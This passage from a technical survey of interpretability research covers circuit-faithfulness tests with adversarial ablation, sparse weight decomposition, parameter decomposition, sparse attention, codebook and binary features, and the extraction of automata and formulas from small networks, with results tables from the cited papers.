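Ordinary pruning removes everything outside the circuit at once, so the effects of important nodes can cancel out. Suppose one omitted node adds 3 to the score for "her" and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both look irrelevant, even though removing either one alone would change it by 3. A commenter on Drori's post argued that in a large network one can get almost any result by choosing omitted nodes whose effects cancel out as needed.

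The remedy is to keep the circuit and remove only some of the other nodes. If those nodes are irrelevant, it shouldn't matter which ones are removed. There are too many subsets to try them all, so researchers either draw them at random or run an adversarial search for the most damaging one. The search uses gradient ascent, which follows the gradient in the direction that increases the loss.

Removing random subsets of the omitted nodes can miss large effects. Suppose 50 omitted nodes each add 0.1 to a score and another 50 each subtract 0.1. If each node has an even chance of being removed, the score typically changes by about 0.5. An adversary could lower it by 5 by removing only the nodes that add to it.

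Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, compared these tests on an ordinary dense language model with 67 million parameters. Their units were small pieces of the weight matrices, from a method called parameter decomposition. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers pruned the pieces to explain this prediction in two ways. Removing all the omitted pieces together led to a graph of 6 pieces, and training against an adversary led to one of 150. The table gives the probability of "her" with each graph:

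| What happens to the omitted pieces | 6 pieces | 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Partly removed, in random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Partly removed, in amounts an adversary chose | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The small graph does well in every row but the last. It has one path that carries femaleness from "princess" and another that responds to the verb "lost", and it also gives "her" when the prompt starts with "The lady". The random test didn't expose any problem. Braun and colleagues explain that the six pieces are enough to favor "her" but don't suppress other paths in the model that favor other words. The small graph is therefore a fair description of two important paths, but not of everything that determines the prediction.

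A second example shows the problem without an adversary. In the prompt `< u , v >`, the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. When the researchers removed certain pieces of layer 1 attention from the full model, this probability fell to 0.015, so those pieces matter. But when they removed the same pieces from the larger graph for this prompt, with everything outside the graph also removed, the probability stayed at about 1. Judged by that test alone, layer 1 attention would seem unnecessary.

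Adversarial tests can fail a correct circuit, because an adversary with enough freedom can exploit random noise in the omitted nodes. The commenter on Drori's post recommended making the adversary choose one set of removals for a whole batch of inputs, so that it can't adapt to each one. Even the 150-piece graph fell below the full model's probability, so it still leaves something out.

The graphs also become much harder to read. Braun and colleagues traced the two main paths in the 150-piece graph but didn't try to understand the rest. For the bracket prompt, the adversary raised the number of pieces from 14 to 158.

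## Finding sparse structure in dense models

The models people rely on have dense weights, and training weight-sparse models to replace them takes too much compute. Researchers have therefore looked for sparse structure in dense models that are already trained. They have trained a sparse model to mirror a dense one, factored a dense model's weight matrices, split its weights into pieces that are each used on only a few inputs, and removed most of the connections between tokens.

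### Bridges to a sparse model

Gao and colleagues trained a four-layer weight-sparse model to follow the computations of an existing four-layer dense model. Before every attention layer and every MLP, a bridge translates between the two models' residual streams. Each bridge is a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's residual channels. Its encoder applies a linear map to the dense activations and keeps only the largest values, and its decoder linearly maps the sparse model's activations back.

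The sparse model and the bridges train together on

loss = next-token loss + translation error + KL(dense, then sparse) + KL(sparse, then dense)

The translation error measures how badly the bridges predict each model's activations from the other's. For the KL terms, the algorithm runs one model up to a bridge, translates the activations and runs the rest of the other model on them. The terms penalize differences between the resulting predictions and those of the dense model alone. Each of the eight sublayers in a four-layer model could come from either model, which makes 2⁸ = 256 mixtures, but training covers only those that switch models once.

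These mixed runs keep the two models aligned at every bridge, which comparing only their final outputs wouldn't do. Between bridges, the sparse model can still compute the same result in a different way.

To test the bridges, the researchers pruned the sparse model on a task and hand-picked a node that seemed to encode a relevant property. They then changed the corresponding direction in the dense model. For example, if a channel is 2 at the opening quote of a double-quoted string and would be −2 if the quote were single, the required change is −4. They multiplied this change by the bridge's weights from that channel to the dense stream and added the result to the dense activations at that token. A steering strength between 0 and 1 scaled the change.

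In the quote experiment, steering a quote-type-sensitive channel at the input to the last attention layer steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quote.

The other experiment used a different sparse model, bridged to the same dense model. The dense model should predict a colon after `while True` and a newline after `return True`. One channel of the sparse model is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which end in a colon. Steering this channel after `return True` made the dense model more likely to predict a colon, though the rise was less steep. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a partial edit of what the dense model represents about the line. The dense model may also store the information in directions that the channel doesn't cover.

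Both experiments show that a readable channel in the sparse model corresponds to a direction that affects the dense model's output. They don't show that the dense model computes this direction the same way the sparse model does, because steering tests only the effects of changing a value. Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary. To save compute, they suggest training bridged models only on a narrow set of important inputs, such as cases of deception or refusal.

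### Factoring the weight matrices

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work on the dense weights directly. They approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two matrices that contain many zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each intermediate unit i in the product AB reads the input channels with nonzero entries in column i of A, combines them into one number, and writes that number to the output channels with nonzero entries in row i of B. Researchers can ablate a unit by replacing its number with an average, as they do with a transcoder's features.

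A and B together can have at most K nonzero entries. Within this limit, the algorithm minimizes the average of ‖hW − hAB‖² over a sample of activations h, so that AB approximates W most accurately on the inputs the model receives. Finding the best factors is intractable, so Yan and colleagues use an approximate method from model compression. It adjusts A with B fixed, then B with A fixed, and keeps only the largest entries each time.

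The method can also minimize the error in W itself, without using activations. With a budget of one quarter of W's entries, this version approximated one of GPT-2's matrices more closely than the version fitted to activations, with a relative error of 0.366 against 0.415, but it did more damage to the model's predictions.

The fit needs little data. For one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small, with a budget of half of W's entries, fitting on 16,384 tokens kept the rise in the model's loss below 0.001. The transcoders in the comparison used about 2 million tokens to reach a similar loss. Yan and colleagues repeated the comparison on one matrix in each of three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and on one in Qwen3.5-27B, where 2,048 tokens were enough.

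Circuits were extracted by ranking the units by their estimated effect on a task and keeping as few as possible. One task was to predict a number greater than an earlier one. With a budget of one quarter of W's entries, 12,303 edges were enough to preserve GPT-2's performance, compared with 184,320 for a transcoder.

Part of that gap comes from counting edges rather than units. Each transcoder feature reads 3,072 inputs and writes to 768 outputs, so 184,320 edges are 48 features. The units of the factored matrix have 768 edges on average, so 12,303 edges are roughly 16 units. Using 16 units is still an improvement on 48 features, but at this budget the factored matrix raised the model's loss by 0.008, more than the transcoder did. A unit with 768 connections is also much harder to trace than a neuron in OpenAI's sparse models, which has a few dozen.

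Yan and colleagues tested whether factoring alone would give small circuits. They split the same matrix into dense factors that reproduce it exactly, once with singular value decomposition (SVD, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces) and once with random directions. Circuits from the dense factors needed more edges than circuits from the sparse factors, but their unit counts were competitive on one of the four tasks and part of another. Sparse factors therefore mainly reduce the number of connections per unit.

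These circuits cover a single matrix, while the rest of the model runs as usual. On a task about Python documentation, three units from the version without activation data preserved 96 percent of the model's score. This may be weak evidence about those three units, because almost any three would score well if the other layers can do most of the task without the matrix.

In a harder test, Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small at once with factored versions that had about 68 percent fewer nonzero weights. The errors accumulated, and the loss was 3.90. They then fine-tuned the nonzero values without changing which entries were zero, and the loss fell to 3.44. A model they trained from scratch using Gao and colleagues' method, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45. Factoring and fine-tuning used 21 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original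 training, while sparse training used 2.9 billion.

On two of the four tasks, the two models had circuits of similar size. On the other two, ablating the circuit in the sparse-trained model hardly hurt performance or even improved it. This is weak evidence against sparse training, because the search in that model covered only MLP channels and left out the attention layers. The model was also far denser than OpenAI's sparsest ones, with about a third of its weights nonzero.

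Some of the units have recognizable meanings. Yan and colleagues had a language model label six high-ranking units for the number task, using text unrelated to that task. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, one to punctuation and one to the names of species. But a matrix has many sparse factorizations, and different data or starting values can lead to different units. Yan and colleagues therefore don't claim that their circuits are unique or complete.

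### Splitting weights into pieces that few inputs need

Sparse Weight Decomposition limits how many connections each unit has. Parameter decomposition is used to find pieces of the network that each matter on few inputs, though a piece can have many connections.

The toy model that stored five features as a pentagon shows what the method should find. Its weight matrix has two rows and five columns, one column per feature. If only feature A is present, only A's column affects the result, so the natural pieces are the five columns. SVD can't find them because it splits a two-row matrix into at most two pieces.

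The earliest version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD, 2025), looks for simple pieces that add up to the original weights, with only a few used on any input. Each piece is as large as the whole model, so a hundred pieces take a hundred times the memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) calls APD impractical because it needs so much computation and is sensitive to its settings.

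Their replacement, SPD, splits each weight matrix into much smaller pieces:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Piece c reads one direction, v_c, from the layer's input and writes one direction, u_c, to its output. A separate network learns to predict each piece's causal importance g_c for every token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). Training then draws a random number r_c between 0 and 1 for each piece and runs the model with

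W′ = Σ [g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c] u_c v_cᵀ

An essential piece always keeps its full strength. A piece with an importance of 0.6 has a strength between 0.6 and 1, and a removable piece can have any strength. One loss is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those made with W′. Another loss, the sum of g_cᵖ over all pieces for a positive constant p, pushes the importances toward zero. A third keeps the sum of the pieces close to W.

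The random strengths help prevent feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks one broad feature into many narrow ones. Suppose training splits one mechanism into ten near-copies and marks only one of them as important on each input. If the other nine were always off, the output would be right. But at random strengths they average half on, so the output is far too large and the loss rises.

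Parameter decomposition can recover known mechanisms in toy models, including ones that don't correspond to single neurons, heads or layers, that act on features in superposition, or that need more than one dimension. Researchers have also used it to find induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, in a transformer trained on a toy version of that task.

Braun and colleagues extended the method to the 67-million-parameter language model whose 6-piece and 150-piece graphs were compared in the previous section. Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) adds adversarial ablations to the random ones and penalizes pieces that are important too often. It uses about 10,000 pieces to represent the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, and 205 of them matter on an average token. When the researchers allowed half as many pieces or up to four times as many, the number in use hardly changed,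 whereas the number of active transcoder latents grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

The pieces reproduce the model less well when the unimportant ones are missing:

| Pieces in use | Loss | Share of the original training compute that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
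| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The increase from 2.71 to 2.94 is larger than it looks, because the original model had already passed 2.94 after an eighth of its training. An adversary using gradient ascent does more damage. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160, even though the adversary had to make the same choices for a whole batch of text. For comparison, zeroing every weight matrix gives 67. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, but the pieces labeled unimportant clearly aren't all irrelevant.

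Unlike transcoders, the method works on attention layers. Most of the attention pieces that Braun and colleagues examined spread across several heads, and many have a clear role. One responds to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Other pieces seem to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input points along the piece's reading direction or against it. A commenter on Braun and colleagues' announcement expected the method to have trouble separating circuits that are active on every token.

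The researchers describe the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in their announcement (narrated by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), 2026). But when Yan and colleagues applied VPD with its original loss to one GPT-2 matrix, it still didn't reproduce the model as well as their other methods did after 1.6 billion tokens, and they had to train it to match the matrix's output instead. Their settings may be partly responsible, but the result suggests that the method isn't yet easy for others to use.

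### Removing connections between tokens

Softmax attention weights are never exactly zero, so every token can receive information from every earlier token, even in a model with few nonzero parameters.

Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, replaced softmax with a function that can give a share of exactly zero. For scores zⱼ,

shareⱼ = max(0, (α − 1)zⱼ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

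where τ is the threshold that makes the shares sum to one. As α approaches 1, the function becomes softmax. With α = 2 and scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, the threshold is 1.25 and the shares are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Softmax would give 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08.

Each head learned its own α during training. On four translation datasets, the models scored slightly higher than ordinary transformers, though they trained at 75 percent of the speed. Many heads in the encoder became very sparse, but others stayed close to softmax, which suggests that some heads need to spread their attention.

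These models learned sparse attention from the start. Draye, Lei and colleagues add it to a trained model in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They put a gate between every pair of tokens:

output(i) = Σⱼ gate(i, j) · share(i, j) · vⱼ

The gate is 1 with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), where σ is the sigmoid, and 0 otherwise. If it is 0, token i receives nothing from token j through that head. The researchers then fine-tune the model to

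minimize the expected number of open gates, subject to cross-entropy ≤ target

An automatically adjusted weight balances closing gates against meeting a target loss. The pressure to close gates increases while the loss is below the target and eases when the loss exceeds it.

| Model | Loss before | Target loss | Attention edges left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
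| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. The GPT-2 experiment used sequences of 64 tokens, which contain 2,080 pairs of a token with itself or an earlier one. If only those pairs count, each head keeps about five connections, so most tokens receive nothing through a given head.

The fine-tuned models also had smaller circuits. Draye and colleagues needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges between components to explain 90 percent of a model's preference for the right answer. In a task of copying a string of letters, the remaining heads showed the pattern of induction heads. The researchers tried both zero and mean ablation on each model and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit, a criterion that Drori came to doubt.

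Sparse attention also makes attribution graphs easier to follow. In an ordinary model, dozens of attention heads can carry the influence of one feature on another, so it is hard to tell which head is responsible. When most gates are closed, only a few heads could be responsible. However, the MLPs and weight matrices stay dense.

### Explaining the original or a substitute

The four methods make different things sparse, and only some of them describe the model that the researchers started with:

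| Method | What becomes sparse | Training cost | Largest model | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | Weights of a second model | A new weight-sparse model and its bridges | 4 layers | A substitute tied to the original's activations |
| Sparse Weight Decomposition | Two factors of each matrix | Thousands of tokens for one matrix, 21 million for GPT-2 Small | 27 billion parameters (one matrix), GPT-2 Small (all blocks) | A close approximation of one matrix, or a fine-tuned substitute |
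| Parameter decomposition | The pieces needed on each input | Training the pieces and a network that predicts their importance | 67 million parameters (VPD) | The original weights |
| Sparse attention | Connections between tokens | Fine-tuning the model | 7 billion parameters | A fine-tuned substitute |

VPD describes the original weights because its pieces and a small remainder add up to them exactly. The claim that some pieces don't matter on a given input still has to be tested. The pieces are also dense. One piece of an MLP matrix in the 67-million-parameter model connects 768 residual channels to 3,072 neurons, so people have to infer its role from the inputs on which it matters.

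Fine-tuning can change how a model does a task while leaving its loss almost the same. Draye and colleagues illustrate this with two small transformers that both add two-digit numbers correctly. The ordinary model spreads information across all tokens, while the one trained with a penalty on attention edges uses a few clear connections, so a circuit from the sparse model would describe the ordinary one poorly.

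That matters less if people use the substitute instead of the original. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the main limitation of sparse attention, but a company could deploy the fine-tuned model and study its circuits directly. This may be practical, since OLMo-7B kept most of its performance on a range of benchmarks after losing more than 99 percent of its attention edges. A bridged weight-sparse model is too inefficient to deploy, so its circuits are useful only if they also hold in the dense model.

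## Replacing continuous activations with discrete codes

A record of when a feature is active describes it completely only if the size of its activation doesn't matter, and for the channel that holds nesting depth it does. Gao and colleagues tested how often magnitude matters in their pruned circuits by limiting every node to two values, ℓ and r:

node value = ℓ if x < (ℓ + r)/2, otherwise r

To find starting values, they tried three thresholds between each node's lowest and highest activations, averaging the activations below each threshold to get ℓ and those above it to get r. If a node's activations are 0, 0.2, 1.8 and 2, a threshold of 1 gives ℓ = 0.1 and r = 1.9. They then trained the circuits while gradually changing the function from one that leaves x unchanged to a sharp step.

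Many circuits still did their tasks, though the results were very noisy. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed tended to make its circuits easier to binarize. So did allowing more nonzero weights at a fixed width, which makes circuits larger. The sparsest weights therefore don't give the most discrete activations, perhaps because each connection has to carry more information when there are few of them.

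Some nodes are hard to reduce to two values. One node in the nested-list task has three meanings (outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one), so a two-valued version has to merge two of them. Some attention keys grow steadily through the context, which makes a head attend more to recent tokens. Gao and colleagues still consider these nodes understandable, but a full explanation has to cover how large their activations are as well as when they are active.

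### How a codebook works

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, made discreteness part of the network. They took trained transformers and added codebooks, which are tables of learned vectors called codes, usually 10,000 per table. A codebook can sit at the output of each attention head, at the output of each MLP, or at both. It compares the activation a with every code c by cosine similarity, which depends on their directions and ignores their lengths:

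similarity(a, c) = (a · c) / (‖a‖ ‖c‖)

The codebook selects the k most similar codes and replaces the activation with their sum. Here is a codebook with four codes, applied to the activation (3, 1):

| Code | Vector | Similarity to (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 0.95 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 0.71 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −0.45 |
| 4 | (0, −2) | −0.32 |

With k = 2, the codebook selects codes 1 and 2, and the rest of the network receives (3, 2). The activations (6, 2) and (3, 1.2) select the same two codes, so later layers receive the same vector for both. This codebook can produce at most six vectors, one for each pair of codes. A top-k autoencoder would also select two latents, but it would multiply each direction by a continuous value.

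The selection has no useful slope, so Tamkin and colleagues train through it with the straight-through estimator. The selected codes receive gradients and the others receive none. The training loss is

loss = next-token loss + mean squared error between a and its replacement

In the example, the second term is (0² + 1²)/2 = 0.5. Without it, codes can keep growing, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on their length. The error term changes only the codes, because using it to change the activations damaged the network.

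### Finding known hidden states

To check what the codes represent, Tamkin and colleagues trained a small transformer on data from a finite-state machine, a system that is always in one of a fixed set of states. Their machine has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and from each state it moves at random to one of ten possible next states. The transformer receives the states as single digits, so 18, 00, 39 becomes 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9, and it has to learn which digits belong together.

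In a version that selected one code per codebook, the researchers found codes for single states and for a state followed by a particular digit. There are 686 such state-and-digit combinations but only 128 neurons in each MLP layer, so the combinations can't each have their own neuron.

They measured how well a code detects a state by its precision, the share of the code's activations that occur when the state is present. For each code, they searched for the neuron with the highest precision at the same recall, the share of the state's occurrences that are detected. The codes averaged 97.1 percent precision, and the best neurons averaged 70.5 percent.

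Across 500 random transitions, swapping the active state codes in the MLP layers for those of another state moved the model's predictions toward those for that state. Swapping state-and-digit codes made the predictions almost identical. Swapping codes in a single MLP layer had much less effect. The model seems to store the state in several layers, so editing only one could make an important code look irrelevant.

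This is strong evidence that the codes have the meanings the researchers gave them. But the model they examined was much worse at the task than the original:

| Codebooks | Codes selected in each | Generated transitions that are valid |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 96.8% |
| Attention only | 1 | 96.4% |
| Attention and MLP (the model examined) | 1 | 63.7% |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 91.5% |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 95.8% |

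Next-token accuracy fell only from 46.4 to 45.3 percent in the examined model, but this small drop does not reflect most of the damage. Selecting 128 codes restores the lost ability, but a person then has to interpret all of them at once.

The codes were also less specific in later layers, where several states often shared one code. These states tended to have similar next-token predictions, so the model may merge them as it moves from identifying the state to predicting the next token.

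### Codebooks in language models

Tamkin and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models with codebooks. In a one-layer, 21-million-parameter model of children's stories (TinyStories), attention codebooks with k = 8 lowered next-token accuracy from 59.3 to 57.9 percent. The cost was higher in a 24-layer, 410-million-parameter model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103):

| Model | Next-token accuracy |
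|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codebooks | 50.5% |
| Attention codebooks, k = 8 | 46.7% |
| Attention codebooks, k = 64 | 48.4% |
| MLP codebooks, k = 100 | 42.5% |
| MLP output split into 16 parts, k = 64 for each | 48.5% |
| 160 million parameters, no codebooks | 46.8% |

The model with k = 8, which the researchers studied most closely, is about as accurate as an ordinary model less than half its size. Even with a fast search for the most similar codes, the 410-million-parameter codebook model generated text at about half the speed of the original model.

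The original weights have to adapt to the codebooks. When the researchers froze those weights and trained only the codes, accuracy on Wikipedia dropped to 31 percent. Codebook features therefore describe a fine-tuned substitute for the original model, as with the sparse-attention models in the previous section.

Many codes have a recognizable meaning, such as months, years in the 2000s or names that start with B. Some are active near the relevant word instead of on it. One code for fighting is active on "the" but not on "quarrel" right after it, perhaps because the model stores information at a neighboring token and retrieves it later through attention. The researchers wrote text-matching rules for some of the clearer codes, and the codes matched these rules with over 30 percent higher precision than the best neurons. They note that choosing codes that already looked interpretable may have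 slightly biased the comparison in the codes' favor.

To steer a model, they looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens of a text and seemed to represent its topic. They then switched these codes on at every token while the model wrote:

| Topic | Texts mentioning it normally | With one code switched on per codebook | With all selected codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95% |
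| Video games | 2.5% | 55% | 75% |
| Movies | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90% |

The model often introduced the topic several words later, where it fitted the sentence. The scores are crude because they count keywords, so any text containing "game" counts as mentioning video games. The children's stories generated with steering were also often incoherent. Still, the codes clearly affect what the model writes about.

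These experiments show that discreteness has advantages beyond sparsity. A code is either on or off, so a search can return every token on which it is active without the threshold that the comparison with neurons required. Researchers can also swap one code for another without choosing a steering strength. In a small model, a person can even list all the cases. For example, the first MLP codebook in the finite-state-machine model used only 11 of its 10,000 codes.

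Larger discrete states soon become too numerous to list. Choosing 8 codes from a codebook of 10,000 carries at most 91 bits, far fewer than the 16,384 bits in an ordinary vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers. But that still allows about 2 × 10²⁷ combinations for a single codebook at a single token. A person can look up any single code but must assume that the codes keep their meanings in combination.

### Binary features without changing the model

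Sparse autoencoders and transcoders leave the original model unchanged, and later researchers made their latents binary instead of continuous. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) did this to remove the weak activations that often don't fit a feature's description. One continuous feature they tested responded to documentation inside Python code across the top 70% of its activation range, but to unrelated text when weakly active.

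The binary version keeps the k largest latents and sets each positive one to exactly 1. Training uses the sigmoid surrogate gradient. Most of the experiments used transcoders on SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. Averaged over features, the binary latents matched their descriptions at least as well as the continuous ones did, but inserting the binary transcoder into the model raised the loss more than inserting the continuous one did.

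The improvement mostly disappeared when Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature's score by how often it was active, as the Google DeepMind team had recommended. The binary transcoder had more features that were active extremely often, including one with no recognizable meaning that was active on over half of all tokens. No continuous feature was active on more than 10 percent of tokens. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information carried by weak activations had moved into these very frequent features.

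They can't recommend binary features for most purposes, and they suspect that some polysemanticity can't be eliminated. However, in a single training run on the 1.7-billion-parameter version of SmolLM2, binary features scored higher even after weighting (0.80 against 0.66 on one test). After further fine-tuning on the smaller model, binary features also did better at sparse probing in three of the four layers tested.

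High scores can still be misleading. A binary feature described as responding to the verb "search" and its variants got perfect scores, even though it was inactive on some occurrences of the word. The test compares passages where the feature is active with random passages, which rarely contain "search", so it seldom detects these missed occurrences.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, discourage very frequent features during training. If pᵢ is the share of a batch on which feature i is on, their penalty is proportional to

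−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A feature that is on for 1 percent of the batch adds 0.07 to the sum, and one that is on for 40 percent adds 0.53. Another penalty discourages features from turning on together.

In layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B, an open model from Meta, this produced 5,464 usable features, compared with 3,417 from a top-k autoencoder of the same width. In layer 5, the top-k autoencoder found more. The layer 11 features were also harder to describe than the top-k autoencoder's, with an average score of 0.36 against 0.44. Cho and colleagues attribute the lower scores to complex features that are hard to put into words. That may be true of some features, but meaningless ones would also score poorly.

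They also report that making the features binary did not lose significantly more information. Their reconstruction errors were close to those of the top-k autoencoder, but in layer 9 the error was 30 times that of a standard autoencoder with an L1 penalty.

Work on vector quantization, which replaces an activation with its nearest code, has also continued. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) assigns each token's representation to one code and treats the tokens that share a code as examples of a concept. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) starts the codes at the centers of clusters in the data so that fewer go unused, though Tamkin and colleagues found no benefit from this in their models. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) turns traces of a model's reasoning into discrete tokens that a separate decoder can read as text. A shared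 code shows that activations are similar, but showing that the model uses them in the same way requires an intervention, such as swapping states in the finite-state machine.

### When two values are too few

Cho and colleagues measured the effect of giving their features more than two values. They combined several binary units into one number before decoding, so that two units give four levels (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1) and four units give 16. In layer 11, four levels reduced the reconstruction error by 30 percent and 16 levels by 40 percent. The number of usable features fell from 5,464 to 2,841. The researchers think it fell because a continuous property, such as the amount of red in a color, takes several binary features to represent, and the extra levels merge these into one. A method that finds more binary features therefore hasn't necessarily found more concepts.

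Some properties may not fit on a single scale either. A hue on a color wheel has two coordinates, and approximating it in 10-degree steps would take 36 on-off features. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) groups features into blocks that can represent such properties. In DINOv3, a vision model, blocks with two to four dimensions described the activations in fewer bits than one-dimensional features did, at every dictionary width and sparsity tested. Quirke and colleagues suggest combining binary and continuous features and using the data to determine how many of each to include.

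Deciding how many values are enough also requires a good measure of what rounding destroys. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) argues that perplexity, which is computed from the cross-entropy, can rank rounding methods correctly while understating the damage. Its main evidence is that models' ability to continue repeated patterns changes when their activations have only 3 bits, though its estimates are also least certain there. To locate the damage, the study restores the full-precision values of selected autoencoder features and leaves the rest of the activation rounded. If a lost ability returns, it depended on the exact size of those features.

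## Extracting automata and formulas from recurrent and small networks

The researchers who tested codebook features knew which finite-state machine had produced their data. Other researchers start from a small trained network and try to recover the machine, or a formula or program, without knowing it in advance. Much of this work uses recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a state vector h from each step to the next:

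hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

yₜ = g(hₜ)

Here xₜ is the current symbol and yₜ is the output. Anything the network retains about earlier symbols must be in h. A full description therefore needs only two functions, one that updates the state and one that maps each state to an output. A transformer is harder to describe this way because it can attend to every earlier token.

### Building an automaton from a network's answers

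A deterministic finite automaton is a finite-state machine in which the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. Some states are marked "accept", and the automaton accepts a string if it is in one of them after reading the whole string.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, built automata from networks that classify strings. They used L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton through membership queries, which test whether a string is accepted, and equivalence queries, which test a proposed automaton and return a string it misclassifies if it is wrong. They used the trained network to answer both kinds of query.

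Suppose a network accepts strings of 0s and 1s in which the number of 1s is a multiple of three. The network accepts the empty string and "0", so L* gives them the same state. It rejects "1", which therefore needs a second state. It also rejects "10" and "11", so L* has no reason yet to add a third, and it proposes a two-state automaton that rejects every string containing a 1. The equivalence query returns "111", which the network accepts. L* then checks what happens when one more 1 follows each string:

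| String so far | Network's answer | Answer after one more 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Accept | Reject |
| 1 | Reject | Reject |
| 11 | Reject | Accept |

All three rows differ, so the automaton needs three states. The row for "110" would match the one for "11", and the row for "111" would match the one for the empty string, so three are enough.

Answering a membership query only takes one run of the network. Equivalence queries are harder because there are infinitely many strings to check, and random ones seldom reveal an error if the network rejects almost everything. Weiss and colleagues instead divide the space of state vectors into regions and treat each region as a state, which gives a second, rougher automaton. They step through both automata in parallel until the two conflict, then run the network on the strings involved. If the L* automaton is wrong, they have a counterexample. If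 the rough automaton is wrong, one of its regions mixes vectors that behave differently, so they split that region and start again.

The method took less than two seconds to recover each of seven standard test languages, which need at most five states. The researchers also trained networks with up to 500 hidden units on random 10-state automata with three letters. The extracted automata agreed with these networks on at least 99.8 percent of random strings, including strings of 1,000 letters. An older method, which cuts every dimension of a network's state in half, creates 2⁵⁰ regions for the smallest of these networks. It often produced more than 60,000 states and still hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

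The searches were most useful on networks that seemed perfect. One network, trained to recognize balanced parentheses mixed with letters, made no errors on about 44,600 training strings. No finite automaton can recognize balanced parentheses at unlimited nesting depth. Each automaton that L* proposed was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample added one level. The search reached depth 8, while random sampling reached depth 2. The search then found an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted.

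### Why an automaton doesn't explain the weights

L* builds its automaton from the network's accept or reject decisions, and the state vectors only help to find strings worth testing. Two networks with different weights that accept the same strings would give the same automaton if the extraction ran to completion, because L* always produces the smallest automaton that fits those decisions. Each state corresponds to a real difference in how the network classifies some strings, but the automaton doesn't show which units store that difference. Even when the search finds no more conflicts, the automaton may classify an untested string differently from the network.

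A network can also be much more complicated than its task. Weiss and colleagues trained one on a simple pattern for email addresses, and it made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After about three minutes, L* produced a candidate automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance, and the extraction ran out of time. The researchers suspect that no small automaton could describe what this network had learned.

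These limits make L* hard to apply to language models. It needs an answer for every combination of state and next symbol. Ten states and three letters give only 30 combinations, but 1,000 states and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens give 50 million. L* also can't tolerate noise. Later work on recurrent networks still extracts a finite-state machine, but reads it from the hidden states, as MIPS does below.

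### Fitting formulas to the parts of a network

Automata suit networks that process discrete symbols. For continuous quantities, researchers use symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs. A typical program changes candidate formulas at random and keeps those that are accurate and short. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the search works only for functions with few inputs.

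Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues used a network to divide the search for a formula into smaller searches (*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, 2020). Suppose an unknown law combines two functions, and finding each one requires searching a billion formulas. Finding both at once could require searching 10¹⁸ combinations. If a trained network already computes the two functions separately, two searches of a billion formulas each are enough.

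They trained graph networks to predict how simulated particles accelerate. For every pair of particles, one small network produces a message, which is a list of up to 100 numbers. A second network turns the sum of a particle's incoming messages into its acceleration:

messageᵢⱼ = φᵉ(particle i, particle j)

accelerationᵢ = φᵛ(particle i, Σⱼ messageᵢⱼ)

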